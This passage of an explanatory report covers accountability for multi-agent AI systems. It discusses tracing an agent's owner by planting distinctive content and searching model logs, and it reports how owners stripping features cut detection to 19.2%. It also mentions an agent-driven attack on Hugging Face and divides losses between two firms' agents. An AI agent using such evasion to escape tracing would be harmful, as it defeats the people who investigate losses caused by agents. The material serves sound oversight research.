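In the espresso bar example, a café chain that owns all three purchasing agents can require approval for any project above €10,000, however many orders it takes. If three franchisees own the agents, the chain has to get that rule into their contracts and obtain their order records. If the agents belong to strangers, a seller may be the only party that sees all three orders, and it has no reason to object.

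The government has not committed to this advice. Gradient Institute also lets each organisation choose its controls, since preventing a mistake in a meeting room booking justifies less spending than preventing one in a payment.

### Finding the owner of an agent

Someone who suffers a loss may not know whose agent caused it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees the agent's actions, while the company that hosts the model has records linked to a customer account. After the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately, and the source became clear only when they compared their findings.

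In a tracing method first released in May 2026, an authorised body places distinctive content where the agent will read it. The model company then searches its records from that moment for the same content. A unique reference code is enough if the owner isn't trying to avoid tracing, and the search found every code that reached the model.

An owner who wants to stay hidden can remove codes, so Chocron and colleagues also tested combinations of ordinary features, such as the topic and mood of a conversation. With five features, the search found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. When the owner knew the full list of possible features and tried to remove them, the search found only 19.2% of marked conversations. It still found 93.9% of marked web pages, but wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. Hiding also cut the agent's success rate in one set of hacking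 tasks from 39% to 17%.

In a search of 10,000 conversations, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting with nine features lowers that to about 20, but finds only 79% of marked conversations. The matches are therefore only leads, and a model company shouldn't suspend a customer because of one match. The method also can't trace agents whose owners run the model on their own machines.

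### Dividing a loss between two principals

Identifying the owners of both agents doesn't settle what each should pay. Suppose a café's agent asks a bakery's agent for "the usual Friday order", meaning 30 pastries. The bakery's agent looks up the previous Friday, when the café catered a wedding, and sends 300. The café can't sell the extra 270, which cost €2 each, so €540 is lost.

The €540 loss would not have occurred if the café's agent had given a number or if the bakery's agent had asked for one. By the counterfactual test, each agent caused the whole loss, so causation alone can't determine how to divide it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that harm emerging from many reasonable actions is attributable only to the participating agents together. It recommends assigning accountability to roles in advance.

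Agreeing to split such losses equally, at €270 each, would be simple, but it would ignore which firm could have prevented the mistake more cheaply. If the bakery can add a compulsory quantity field to its order form for €50, while the café would have to spend €5 a week checking its agent's messages, the bakery should bear the loss until it adds the field. After that, the café should pay if its agent enters the wrong number, so that each firm has a reason to fix the part it controls.

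An agreement between two firms doesn't bind a customer or neighbour whom their agents harm. Many legal systems let an injured outsider claim the full loss from either wrongdoer, who can then seek a share from the other. This protects the victim when one firm is bankrupt or impossible to trace. It also means that a firm able to pay has a strong reason to find out whose agents its own agent deals with. A court must still decide who counts as a wrongdoer, and Idowu and colleagues note that the candidates include the model's developer and the platform's operator as well as the firms that deployed the agents.
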